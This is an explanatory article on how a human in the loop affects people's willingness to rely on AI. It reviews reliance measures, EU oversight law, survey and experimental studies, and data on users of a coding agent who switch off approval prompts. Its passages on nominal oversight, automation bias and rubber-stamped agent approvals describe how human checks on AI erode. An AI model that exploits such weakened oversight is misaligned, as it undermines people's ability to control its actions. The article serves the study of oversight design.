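# How a human in the loop affects willingness to use AI for mission-critical tasks

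## What is a human in the loop, and how is willingness to use AI measured?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can change, each output of an AI system before it takes effect. Hospitals, armed forces and lawmakers mostly use the phrase when explaining why an AI system may do work in which errors are serious. The idea is that the system will sometimes be wrong, and a person will be there to notice.

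*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes two fictional hospitals in the same town that are short of staff and use an AI tool called DocBot to draw up treatment plans. At AutoMedica the plans take effect unchanged, while doctors at BetterTogether review them and make changes where they see fit. Will patients accept the plans more readily at BetterTogether, and should they?

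Researchers can find out whether patients are more willing to use an AI's plans when a doctor reviews them by asking patients or observing their choices. Whether the review improves the plans depends on how often doctors catch a bad plan and how often they spoil a good one. In-Mind warns that a doctor's presence can raise trust in plans without making them more accurate, so greater willingness does not show that the plans are better.

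### Who supervises, and how closely

Planning treatment is a safety-critical task, meaning that failure can injure or kill. "Mission-critical" is a wider term for any task whose failure causes serious harm or stops an organisation from doing its essential work. A bank whose payment system goes down for a day has had a mission-critical failure, even if nobody is hurt. Most duties under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, apply to systems labelled "high-risk", a category that matches neither term. The examples in the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, include robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport, but also software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit.

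With a human in the loop, nothing happens until somebody acts. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human out of the loop, as at AutoMedica, the AI acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. A good way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens when the supervisor dozes off. In the loop, the plan waits; on the loop, it goes ahead. (The line blurs in practice. Someone who approves a hundred plans an hour without reading them is in the loop on paper only.)

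People also use the phrase more loosely than this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to any approach in which people take part in a system's operation, whether by giving feedback, validating outputs, making decisions or labelling data. The paper traces this usage to aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses become training data. A person who labels scans for a developer is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but that role gives them no way to help a patient whose current plan is wrong.

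Anyone promised human oversight needs to know what the overseer can see and change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. Oversight is effective, on this account, to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. To intervene, an overseer must understand when action is necessary and have enough control to carry it out. Poor design can leave someone responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so. The paper also distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from slower kinds, such as a developer watching for a gradual fall in accuracy over many patients, or a compliance officer enforcing regulations. A patient told that "humans oversee DocBot" will probably picture a doctor reading their plan, but the statement could be true of any of these kinds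 of oversight.

It also matters whether the supervisor is the person whose willingness is being measured. For a patient at BetterTogether, the doctor is a third-party supervisor, meaning someone who checks or controls the AI but is not the user, patient or passenger. For the doctor, who uses DocBot and can correct it, this is a case of the user as supervisor. The same review step can therefore be either case, depending on whether the experimenters asked the patient or the doctor.

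Gaube and colleagues give an example involving more people. Software marks suspected bleeding on a head scan, an emergency clinician reads the scan with its help and decides what to do, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. The clinician is a user who can overrule the software, and the radiologist is a third party. The user's double role, using the software and overseeing it, is spreading outside hospitals. Mitchell and colleagues note that AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little direction, ask their users for permission as they go, and that users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

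The patient is considering a promise that someone else will be careful and skilled, while the doctor is considering a power of their own and the extra work and blame that come with it. There is no particular reason to expect them to respond alike, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

### Comfort, trust, willingness and reliance

Studies that report "acceptance" of AI may have measured different things. Comfort is how a person feels about an arrangement, and a questionnaire can measure it by asking them to rate, for example, how comfortable they would be if an AI planned their treatment. Trust is the expectation that the system will do the job well when the person cannot fully check its work. Willingness to use is a person's readiness, stated or observed, to accept the system for a given task. Reliance is the extent to which a person acts on the system's output, regardless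 of how much they say they trust it.

Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but not always. A nurse may distrust an alarm and still respond to it every time because the ward's rules require it. A patient may feel uneasy about DocBot and still go to AutoMedica because BetterTogether has no free bed.

A trust rating may also reflect trust in something other than the AI. Someone who gives BetterTogether's plans a higher score than AutoMedica's may simply trust doctors, and think no better of DocBot than before. This matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether patients have formed a sensible view of the tool, though it hardly matters to a hospital manager who wants patients to turn up.

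Survey answers are also a poor guide to behaviour. A respondent can choose the hospital with the doctors without any delay, whereas a real patient might have to wait an extra three weeks for the doctors' review. A questionnaire that sets the hospitals side by side draws attention to the one difference between them, but a real patient usually deals with a single hospital and may not know that it uses AI. Many respondents are also imagining a system they have never encountered. According to In-Mind, the evidence on acceptance comes partly from members of the public who imagine that AI could soon be used in high-risk settings, and attitudes will probably change as people become familiar with it. Survey answers are still good evidence of what people will say to a pollster, a manager or an elected representative, but a preference on a seven-point scale is weaker evidence of whether someone would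 sign a consent form.

Observed choices can also misrepresent willingness. The patient who went to AutoMedica because no bed was available elsewhere counts as willing in the hospital's records. A researcher has to know what the alternatives were to infer willingness from behaviour.

### Measuring reliance

For numerical judgements there is a standard laboratory measure, the weight of advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the participant has moved:

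weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of complications at 50 per cent, DocBot's estimate is 80, and the doctor then settles on 60. The doctor has moved 10 points out of a possible 30, so the weight of advice is 10/30 = 0.33. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, 0.5 means the doctor moved halfway towards it, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. The value is negative if the doctor moves away from the advice and above 1 if the doctor overshoots it. If the advice equals the doctor's first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the case can't be used.

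The measure suits experiments on supervision because a researcher can give everyone the same advice, vary only the label ("from an AI" or "from an AI, with a doctor's review"), and compare the weights. But the average weight can mislead, because a mean of 0.33 could come from everyone moving a third of the way toward the advice or from a third of the people fully adopting it while the rest ignored it.

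More seriously, the formula does not include the correct answer. The doctor in the example has a weight of advice of 0.33 whether the patient's real risk was 80 per cent, in which case the doctor changed the estimate too little, or 50 per cent, in which case the doctor should not have changed it at all.

Appropriate reliance means following AI outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Measuring it takes two rates:

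- Correct switching: among the cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Correct keeping: among the cases in which the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept that answer.

In-Mind supplies figures that make a convenient illustration. DocBot is right for 90 patients in 100, and doctors working alone are right for 80. Suppose in addition that the doctor's errors have nothing to do with DocBot's. Then 100 patients divide up like this:

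| Doctor's first answer | DocBot's advice | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 |

If the doctor doesn't change agreed answers and never reaches a right answer from two wrong ones, the number of patients who get a correct plan is 72 + 18 × (correct switching) + 8 × (correct keeping).

A doctor who always defers to DocBot has a correct-switching rate of 100 per cent and a correct-keeping rate of zero. That gives 90 correct plans, the same number AutoMedica gets without paying for a doctor. A doctor who tosses a coin at every disagreement gets 85, which is five more than the doctor would get alone, despite using no discernment, but five fewer than DocBot would get alone. To do better than 90, the doctor has to tell good advice from bad. One who accepts nine in ten of the good corrections and resists half of the bad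 ones gets about 92. The maximum is 98, and even that is probably too high, because cases that are hard for the doctor are likely to be hard for DocBot too, which leaves fewer cases where one can correct the other's mistake.

Both rates matter because accuracy alone doesn't show which of these doctors is at work. Whenever the AI is more accurate than the doctor, following it more often raises accuracy, so a hospital could record steady improvement while its doctors gradually stopped catching any of the AI's errors.

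Calculating the rates requires a recorded first answer, but a doctor at BetterTogether may see DocBot's plan before forming any view. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making up their own minds, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Experimenters collect the first answer before showing the advice, so the advice can't influence that answer, but this makes the task slightly different from the real job.

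Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. A clinician reading a head scan shows this bias by accepting a false mark for bleeding, or by looking less carefully and missing a bleed because the software marked nothing. Automation bias lowers the rate of correct keeping. It can also stop the person from forming an independent answer, and the rate does not capture that loss.

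Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that is at least as good as the alternative. A patient who turns down an AI system that is worse than the available doctor is being sensible, so a study that counts every refusal as aversion will overestimate it. With In-Mind's figures, a doctor who overrules DocBot at every disagreement would show algorithm aversion, because this loses 18 correct plans and saves only 8. One doctor can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, by accepting routine plans without enough scrutiny and resisting unusual ones too much. An average over both kinds of plan may then look balanced.

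### What European law requires

European lawmakers have written human supervision into two major laws, which approach it from different sides.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using it) to put in place, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Finally, they must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, although a doctor,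 for example, can know about the bias and still have it.

Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve every output, so a human on the loop could satisfy it. The requirements are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as identifying people by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is considered disproportionate under that law.

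As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, left Article 14 unchanged but postponed its starting date. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. A tool like DocBot would normally get the later date as a medical device. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

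The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Its *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person keeps at least the right to obtain human intervention, to put their point of view and to contest the decision, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, a copy of the official text. The limits are tighter for health data, so AutoMedica would need its patients' explicit consent,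 or a law that serves a substantial public interest, before DocBot alone could decide on their treatment.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so BetterTogether's plans fall outside it if doctors actually review them. A hospital therefore has a legal reason to put a doctor in the loop, whether or not the doctor improves the plans.

The wording of Article 22 may still change. The European Commission has proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article's structure. The governments agreed on their negotiating position only in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital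 Omnibus*, and they had yet to negotiate with the Parliament.

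## Do people accept AI more readily when they know that another person supervises it?

In a 2024 survey by the software company Salesforce, 35 per cent of respondents said human validation of outputs would make them trust AI more, second only to transparency at 42 per cent (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*). But a survey answer commits respondents to nothing, so a better test is to tell only some of the people judging the same AI system that a person supervises it.

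### Wanting a human and wanting a supervisor

The demand for human control has grown since generative AI became widespread. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves, in November 2022. Both samples were representative of the Swiss population. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven decisions, among them granting a loan, selecting someone for a job interview and releasing a prisoner. The averages over all seven were:

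| Who should decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

In 2023, two-thirds of respondents still wanted people and AI to work together in some form. But the share who wanted supervised AI (second row) fell by about four points, while the share who wanted no AI at all rose by more than seven. Few respondents had wanted AI on its own, and the small decline in their share could be chance. So the growing demand for human control was mostly a demand to keep AI out of the decision, which adding a supervisor doesn't do.

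Baumann and colleagues asked people which arrangement was best, so someone who preferred a human alone may still find a supervised AI more acceptable than an unsupervised one. Answers also depended heavily on the stakes. Only about 3 per cent of respondents accepted AI without human oversight for deciding whether to stop a patient's therapy. For the decisions with the most serious consequences, about 40 per cent of the 2023 sample wanted only humans involved.

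The survey can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, since plenty else happened in those 17 months. The second wave is also more than three years old, and many people who had only read about chatbots then have since used them. The survey still provides a starting point for the experiments, because it shows that most people want a human somewhere in the process but differ on whether the human should check the AI or make the decision.

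### The bare assurance

In an online experiment published in 2021, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo tested the effect of telling people that "humans are still in the decision loop" when AI helps draw up nursing care plans in Japan. Aoki varied whether respondents read this assurance and what purposes they read for using the AI. Respondents then compared a plan made with AI's help with one made without it.

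*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, a review of research on trust in public-sector AI, reports that, as expected, a larger share of respondents trusted the AI-assisted plan more than the ordinary one when they had read that a human was in the loop. The stated purposes made no clear difference. Aoki concluded that people had reservations about fully automated care planning. The review does not give the size of the difference in trust, so the result supports the claim that the assurance helps but not an estimate of how much.

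A plan "prepared with AI assistance" could come from a care manager who briefly consulted a program or from a program that did everything. Some respondents who weren't assured that a human was involved may have imagined that the program did everything. If so, the assurance corrected a guess, and it would raise trust less among people who already assume a human is involved. Aoki also measured initial trust, meaning trust before any contact with the system, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last after someone receives a bad plan.

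A general dislike of algorithms does not explain the effect. The same review describes experiments by Kennedy and colleagues on forecasts of world events and predictions of reoffending. Respondents gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human's, even an expert's, and they gave an expert's decision more weight if the expert had consulted an algorithm. But they still seemed to prefer that a trained person play some part.

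Courts may be different. Yalcin and colleagues, also in the review, found that US residents trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one and were less willing to bring a case before the algorithm, although they recognised that it might be quicker and cheaper. The comparison did not include a supervised algorithm, so it did not measure how much of the lost trust a reviewing judge would restore.

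### A colleague who checks the hiring software

Aoki measured self-reported trust, while Zysk and colleagues measured reliance, using the weight of advice. They compared several kinds of control in one experiment with 181 participants, who each played a team leader filling a vacancy. Participants read a job profile and then three applications, one after another. For each applicant, they rated how well the person fitted the job, saw a recommendation from a program called TalentMatchPro, and gave a final rating.

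TalentMatchPro did not exist. The researchers had written its recommendations in advance, and the recommendations did not depend on anything the participants did. What differed between the four groups was the story about who controlled the program:

| What participants learned or could do | People | Average weight of advice | Standard deviation | p, against no added control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
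| No added control | 46 | 0.06 | 0.64 | – |
| Direct control: they set the program's priorities | 44 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.023 |
| A colleague used the program to reach the recommendation | 47 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.068 |
| An experienced colleague had verified the recommendations | 44 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.011 |

The p value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the type of control made no difference. Researchers usually accept anything below 0.05, but Zysk and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.0125 because running four comparisons makes a chance result more likely. Only verification met that threshold. The gap between 0.06 and 0.33 is 0.27, about half a standard deviation. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.47, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

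All three kinds of control scored well above the first group, but only the difference for verification was statistically significant. This doesn't show that only verification works. Verification beat direct control by only 0.03, and Zysk and colleagues found practically no difference between direct control and the two colleague groups combined. The two colleagues also differed in more than their role, since only the verifier was described as "experienced".

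The first group's average of 0.06 is also somewhat suspect, and every comparison in the experiment depends on it. The standard deviation is ten times the average, which is possible only if some of the 46 people moved away from the advice. The average therefore combines movements toward and away from the advice, rather than describing a slight shift by each person.

The published statistics also contain a discrepancy. Zysk and colleagues report their overall test of the four groups as F(3, 183). The second number should be the number of participants minus the number of groups, which is 177 for 181 people; 183 corresponds to 187 people. They started with 194 people and flagged seven for answering suspiciously fast. Dropping all seven would leave 187, but they describe dropping only five of them and then eight more people whose first rating equalled the advice, which leaves 181. Redoing the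 test with 181 people and the published averages and spreads gives an F of about 2.7. The threshold for significance is also about 2.7, so rounding alone could put the result on either side.

Even if the results are taken at face value, people didn't rely on the program much. With a verifying colleague, participants on average moved as far toward the advice as the doctor in the earlier example, who went from 50 to 60 after seeing advice of 80. With no added control, that doctor would have stopped at about 52. This may be partly because participants rated each applicant before seeing the recommendation. Zysk and colleagues note that people rely on an algorithm more when they see its advice first. Participants also encountered the program only three times, so they had little chance to form a view of it.

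Zysk and colleagues did not test whether the recommendations were right, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants should have followed them more closely, and a weight of 0.33 can't be called better than 0.06. Following the recommendations more closely would be sensible if a competent colleague really had checked each one, but no colleague had checked any of them. One sentence about a check was enough to raise reliance, and an employer could display that sentence whether or not anyone did the checking.

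### What a supervisor is worth next to accuracy and cost

In both experiments, control was the main information participants had. People choosing between real services also care about cost and how often the services go wrong. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) tested human involvement alongside those features. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people pairs of options that differ at random in several features and ask which they prefer. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick an option.

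An online panel of 2,143 people in the UK took part in December 2019. Everyone compared systems for processing work visas. Half then compared systems for residents' parking permits where officials had little discretion, and the other half did so for permits where officials had a lot, because the permits depended on need and caring responsibilities. The table gives some of the effects, in percentage points:

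| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials make 75% of the decision, not none of it | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| The algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| A cost of £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

In a study by Horvath and colleagues, more human involvement made a visa system more popular, but a right of appeal had about twice as large an effect and accuracy more than four times as large. The three points in the middle column are barely distinguishable from chance. When officials had wide discretion, support peaked at four points above the baseline when they made a quarter of the decision, and fell as their share grew further. Perhaps people see an official with that much discretion less as a safeguard and more as someone who might play favourites, but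 the study did not test the reason.

They had also expected human involvement to make up for a system's faults, but it mostly didn't. An algorithm that was wrong one time in five put people off about as much when officials made most of the decision as when they made none of it. The clearest exception was expensive parking permits with little discretion, which respondents minded less when officials did more of the work. Adding a supervisor to an inaccurate system would gain an agency very little public approval.

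The experiment probably understates the value of a supervisor somewhat. Even the fully automated option read "An administrator processes the application", with the algorithm making 100 per cent of the decision. So every system included an official, and respondents were judging how much that official decided. It's also hard to picture a person making 75 per cent of a decision about one visa.

The effect of human involvement also varied among respondents. Horvath and colleagues had asked beforehand whether people would rather use an app or deal with an administrator. Among those who leaned towards the administrator, support for visa systems rose from 47 per cent when humans had no share in the decision to 54 per cent when they had the largest share tested. Human involvement made little difference to people who liked apps. The average effect can therefore be small even when human involvement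 matters to some people.

### Checking the decision or making it

The supervisor's exact role may matter more than whether there is one. Two earlier experiments compared an AI that decided alone with an AI under a human supervisor, and neither found a significant difference in how fair people thought the process was. The human supervised every decision in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but looked only at cases where the AI had low confidence in the one by Yurrita and colleagues.

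Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested a stronger human role. They based their study on an algorithm that the city of Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday lets. They first interviewed 21 holiday-rental hosts, who cared a good deal about whether a human took part. They then ran an experiment with 223 online participants. In one version, the AI assessed a reported address and its output triggered a warning letter to the owner. In the other, the AI only flagged the address, and a civil servant weighed its output and decided whether to send the letter.

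This time the human made a large difference. Participants rated the civil servant with AI higher than the AI alone for ability, benevolence and integrity, and about 1.25 points higher for fairness on a seven-point scale. Statistically, the higher ratings for ability could account for the whole fairness gap, and so could the higher ratings for integrity. This suggests that people thought the process fairer because they thought better of whoever was deciding, but the researchers measured everything in one sitting, so the direction of cause is an assumption. Neither the source of the AI's data nor whether it applied fixed rules or calculated a probability had a clear effect by itself on perceived integrity.

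People rated the city as unkind even when a civil servant was involved. On a scale from −3 to +3, benevolence averaged −1.68 for the AI alone and −0.49 with a civil servant. Yurrita and colleagues suspect this is because people can't switch to another provider when they deal with a public authority, or because a warning letter seemed harsh whoever sent it.

Yurrita and colleagues suggest that a human helped here and not before because supervising an AI's decisions is different from making the decision with an AI's advice. That's plausible, and it fits the Swiss survey, in which more people wanted a human decision with AI advice than an AI decision with human oversight. But the researchers also changed their questionnaire. Participants now answered 17 items about the decision-maker's qualities before they rated fairness, which could easily have made them think about the human. Only an experiment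 that tests both roles with the same questionnaire could separate the two explanations.

In the hiring experiment, the colleague who used the program to reach a recommendation had a larger role than the colleague who verified its output, but produced a slightly smaller effect. The difference is well within chance, so this experiment doesn't settle the question either. Zysk and colleagues suggest that participants may not have realised that the first colleague controlled the program, or may not have trusted him to control it well. They mention a 2024 study by Reis and colleagues, in which people were no more willing to follow advice from a human using AI than from AI alone, and another by Haupt and colleagues, in which customers reacted better when human control was evident.

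These findings suggest, at most, that people accept AI more readily when they can see what a human does with the particular output in front of them, such as confirming a recommendation or deciding whether a letter goes out. A general statement that someone supervises the system is less likely to help, although Aoki's assurance had some effect in care planning.

It is less clear whether a supervisor matters more as the stakes rise. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier research studied stakes and human-AI arrangements separately. They varied both at a self-service kiosk for public services, but their 43 participants were too few to detect any but a large difference. Apart from the care plans, hardly any of the experiments here involve a decision that could injure someone if it were wrong.

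The effect seems to shrink as people have more to consider besides the human. Yurrita and colleagues showed each participant one workflow, with a diagram and an example, and including a civil servant raised scores by more than a point out of seven. In the hiring experiment, a sentence about a colleague's check moved people roughly a quarter of the distance further towards the advice, with a wide margin of error. When the official's share was one of six rows in a table, alongside accuracy and cost, it shifted choices by four points at most. People choosing a real service, who also have fees and queues to consider, are probably closer to that last case.

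## Does the power to intervene make people more willing to use AI?

People who hear that somebody else checks an AI's work have to trust that person to be careful. Being able to correct the AI themselves removes that need, and it can have a much larger effect on their willingness to use it. In the hiring experiment, some participants could set the program's priorities but had no further control once its advice appeared. Other researchers have let people change the output itself.

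### How much control people need

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) builds on their earlier finding that most people would use a forecasting algorithm they knew nothing about, but many stopped using it after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it beat a human. Perhaps people find it hard to accept mistakes they expect but aren't allowed to fix. If so, letting them intervene should make the algorithm more acceptable.

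To test this, they gave participants nine facts about each of 20 real American high-school students, such as the student's favourite subject. The task was to predict the student's percentile on a standardised maths test, meaning the percentage of test-takers who scored lower. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or use those of a statistical model built on data from thousands of students. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned a bigger bonus for more accurate forecasts. Some had to take the model as it was or leave it, while others could change its forecasts within limits:

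| Experiment | What people could do to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First (university laboratory) | Nothing | 32% |
| | Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second (online) | Nothing | 47% |
| | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Move each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

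The size of the permitted change made no detectable difference. This is odd if people wanted control to fix the model's errors, because a change of 2 percentiles does little for a forecast that is off by 17 percentiles. In the second experiment, it could raise the bonus by ten cents at most. People who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by only 5 on average, and those who could move it by 2 moved it by only 1.3. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control but not necessarily more of it. They didn't test limits below 2 percentiles, so we don't know whether a purely symbolic power would work as well.

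People want control over forecasts from other people as well as from machines. In a further experiment, the right to move forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46 to 69 per cent. When the forecasts came from another participant, the same right raised the share choosing them from 21 to 41 per cent. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes similar results. Ivanova-Stenzel found that people made too little use of both human and AI agents that were demonstrably better than they were. With Tolksdorf, she found that feedback on performance made people rely on AI more but rarely ended their wish for personal control. So some apparent distrust of AI is probably reluctance to hand a decision to anyone else.

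People made all these choices before they had tried the arrangement. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make ten forecasts using an assigned method, told them how large their errors had been and then let them choose a method for ten more. More than 80 per cent in every group chose to keep using the model in some form. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 per cent now chose to use it with no adjustments, compared with 12 per cent of those who had started with a fixed model.

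Part of the gap could exist because the people with the fixed model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no chance to find out how bad they were at the task. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that people who try to correct a good model learn that they can't improve on it.

### Choosing between an algorithm and a person

In the main experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who rejected the model did the work themselves, and many of them probably overrated their own ability. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) removed the option of working alone. Its 292 participants did the same forecasting task, but with forecasts from either the model or another person who had done the task earlier. They chose the source before each of four blocks of five students. The researchers picked the forecasts so that the two sources never differed by more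 than 2 percentiles, and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

Of the participants, 108 had to submit their chosen source's forecast unchanged, while the other 184 could change it as much as they liked. Even those who couldn't intervene chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, so they showed no aversion to it. Among those who could change the forecast, the share was 7 percentage points higher.

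The 7-point difference isn't directly comparable to the increases of 20 to 40 points in the earlier experiments. Participants could also adjust the other person's forecasts, so the 7 points show only how much more the right to adjust helped the algorithm than it helped the human. Dietvorst and colleagues had found no such difference when they made a similar comparison. Participants in the later experiment could not decline both sources, so it can't show how many people would stop working alone if they could adjust the forecasts.

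Besides control, the two groups differed in whether they always got the source they chose. People under full delegation always did. Those with the right to adjust got the other source 40 per cent of the time, and were told so in advance. Sele and Chugunova did this to test whether people were better at monitoring a source they had picked, and found that they were not. People may think less about a choice that might not count, though it's hard to say which way this would push the result.

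The right to adjust also made people more confident in the forecasts they submitted. Average confidence was 48 out of 100 with that right and 41 without it.

### What people do with the control

The extra confidence was misplaced. Forecasts were slightly less accurate when people could adjust them, off by an average of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 when they couldn't, even though adjustment is meant to serve as quality control and improve accuracy.

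Participants changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, even though the recommended number was already filled in and accepting it took no effort. They changed the algorithm's forecasts as often as the other person's, but when they made a change, they moved the person's forecast nearly a percentile further. Sele and Chugunova interpret this as a sign of automation bias, though it is a faint one.

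More troublingly, participants changed the worst recommendations less often and by less than the rest, whereas a supervisor who is there to catch serious mistakes needs to change them more often and by more. The worst quarter of recommendations missed the student's real score by 26 percentiles or more. Participants changed 60 per cent of these, compared with 64 per cent of the others, and their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3.

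Participants couldn't be expected to know which forecasts were bad, because they saw only the same nine facts as the model. The model goes badly wrong when a student's profile is misleading, for example when a strong student has a terrible day in the exam, and nothing in the profile would tell a human that either. A doctor who can examine the patient is better placed to spot a model's errors. Irlenbusch cites a study of loan decisions by Wang and colleagues, in which people improved on an algorithm by correcting its bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information to question it with. So the forecasting experiment shows that people need more than the power to intervene to catch errors, not that they can't catch them.

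The study also differed greatly from mission-critical work. More than half of the participants were students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and the average age was 24. They got no feedback on their accuracy while they worked, so they couldn't learn when to leave a forecast alone. A bad forecast could cost them at most a bonus of 15 Swiss francs. Higher stakes might make supervisors more careful, or just more eager to interfere.

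Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model did better, which seems to contradict this. But they compared those people with a group in which many had rejected the model and done the work themselves, rather than with a group that had to use it unchanged. In the second round of their third experiment, the average errors were:

| Method people chose | Average error, in percentiles |
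|---|---|
| The model, moved by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model, changed freely | 20.3 |
| Their own forecasts | 24.5 |

People chose their own methods, so some of these differences may come from who chose which method. Still, the figures allow a rough estimate of how control affects average error. Suppose 47 per cent of a workforce will use a fixed model and the rest rely on their own judgement, as in the second experiment. The average error is then about 21.5 percentiles. If letting people make changes of up to 10 percentiles raises the share of users to 71 per cent, the error falls to about 19.8. If the same 71 per cent can make unlimited changes, the error returns to about 21.5, which cancels the gain from wider use.

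An employer should therefore offer only a little control when the task is forecasting exam results. This advice doesn't apply to work in which the AI might occasionally do something disastrous. A nurse who is allowed to change a computed dose by 2 per cent may be happier to use the system, but can't stop a tenfold overdose. People can be won over by far less control than they would need to prevent harm, so their willingness to use an AI doesn't show that they have enough.

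### Approving what an agent does

The experimenters fixed how much control each participant could have, but people who work with AI agents can often change their level of control as they go. The best records of this come from programmers. For a long time, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, needed its user's approval by default before each action, such as running a command, which put a human in the loop. Users could also turn off the approval requests and watch, which put them on the loop.

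For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers at the company examined how this changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let every action through automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was above 40 per cent. Interruptions became more common too. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

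In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users still oversee the agent, but they have moved from approving each step to monitoring the whole and stepping in when necessary. That may well be right, but the interruptions are weak evidence for it. Users who have turned off approval requests can no longer refuse a step when asked, so some of their interruptions simply replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more steering, as Anthropic notes. Nor do the data show how often users stopped something dangerous. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 per cent interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

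The figures also compare people at different stages rather than following a fixed group. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Because every user had the power to intervene, the data can't show whether that power brought anyone to the tool. The data do show that many people who have this power choose to use less of it over time.

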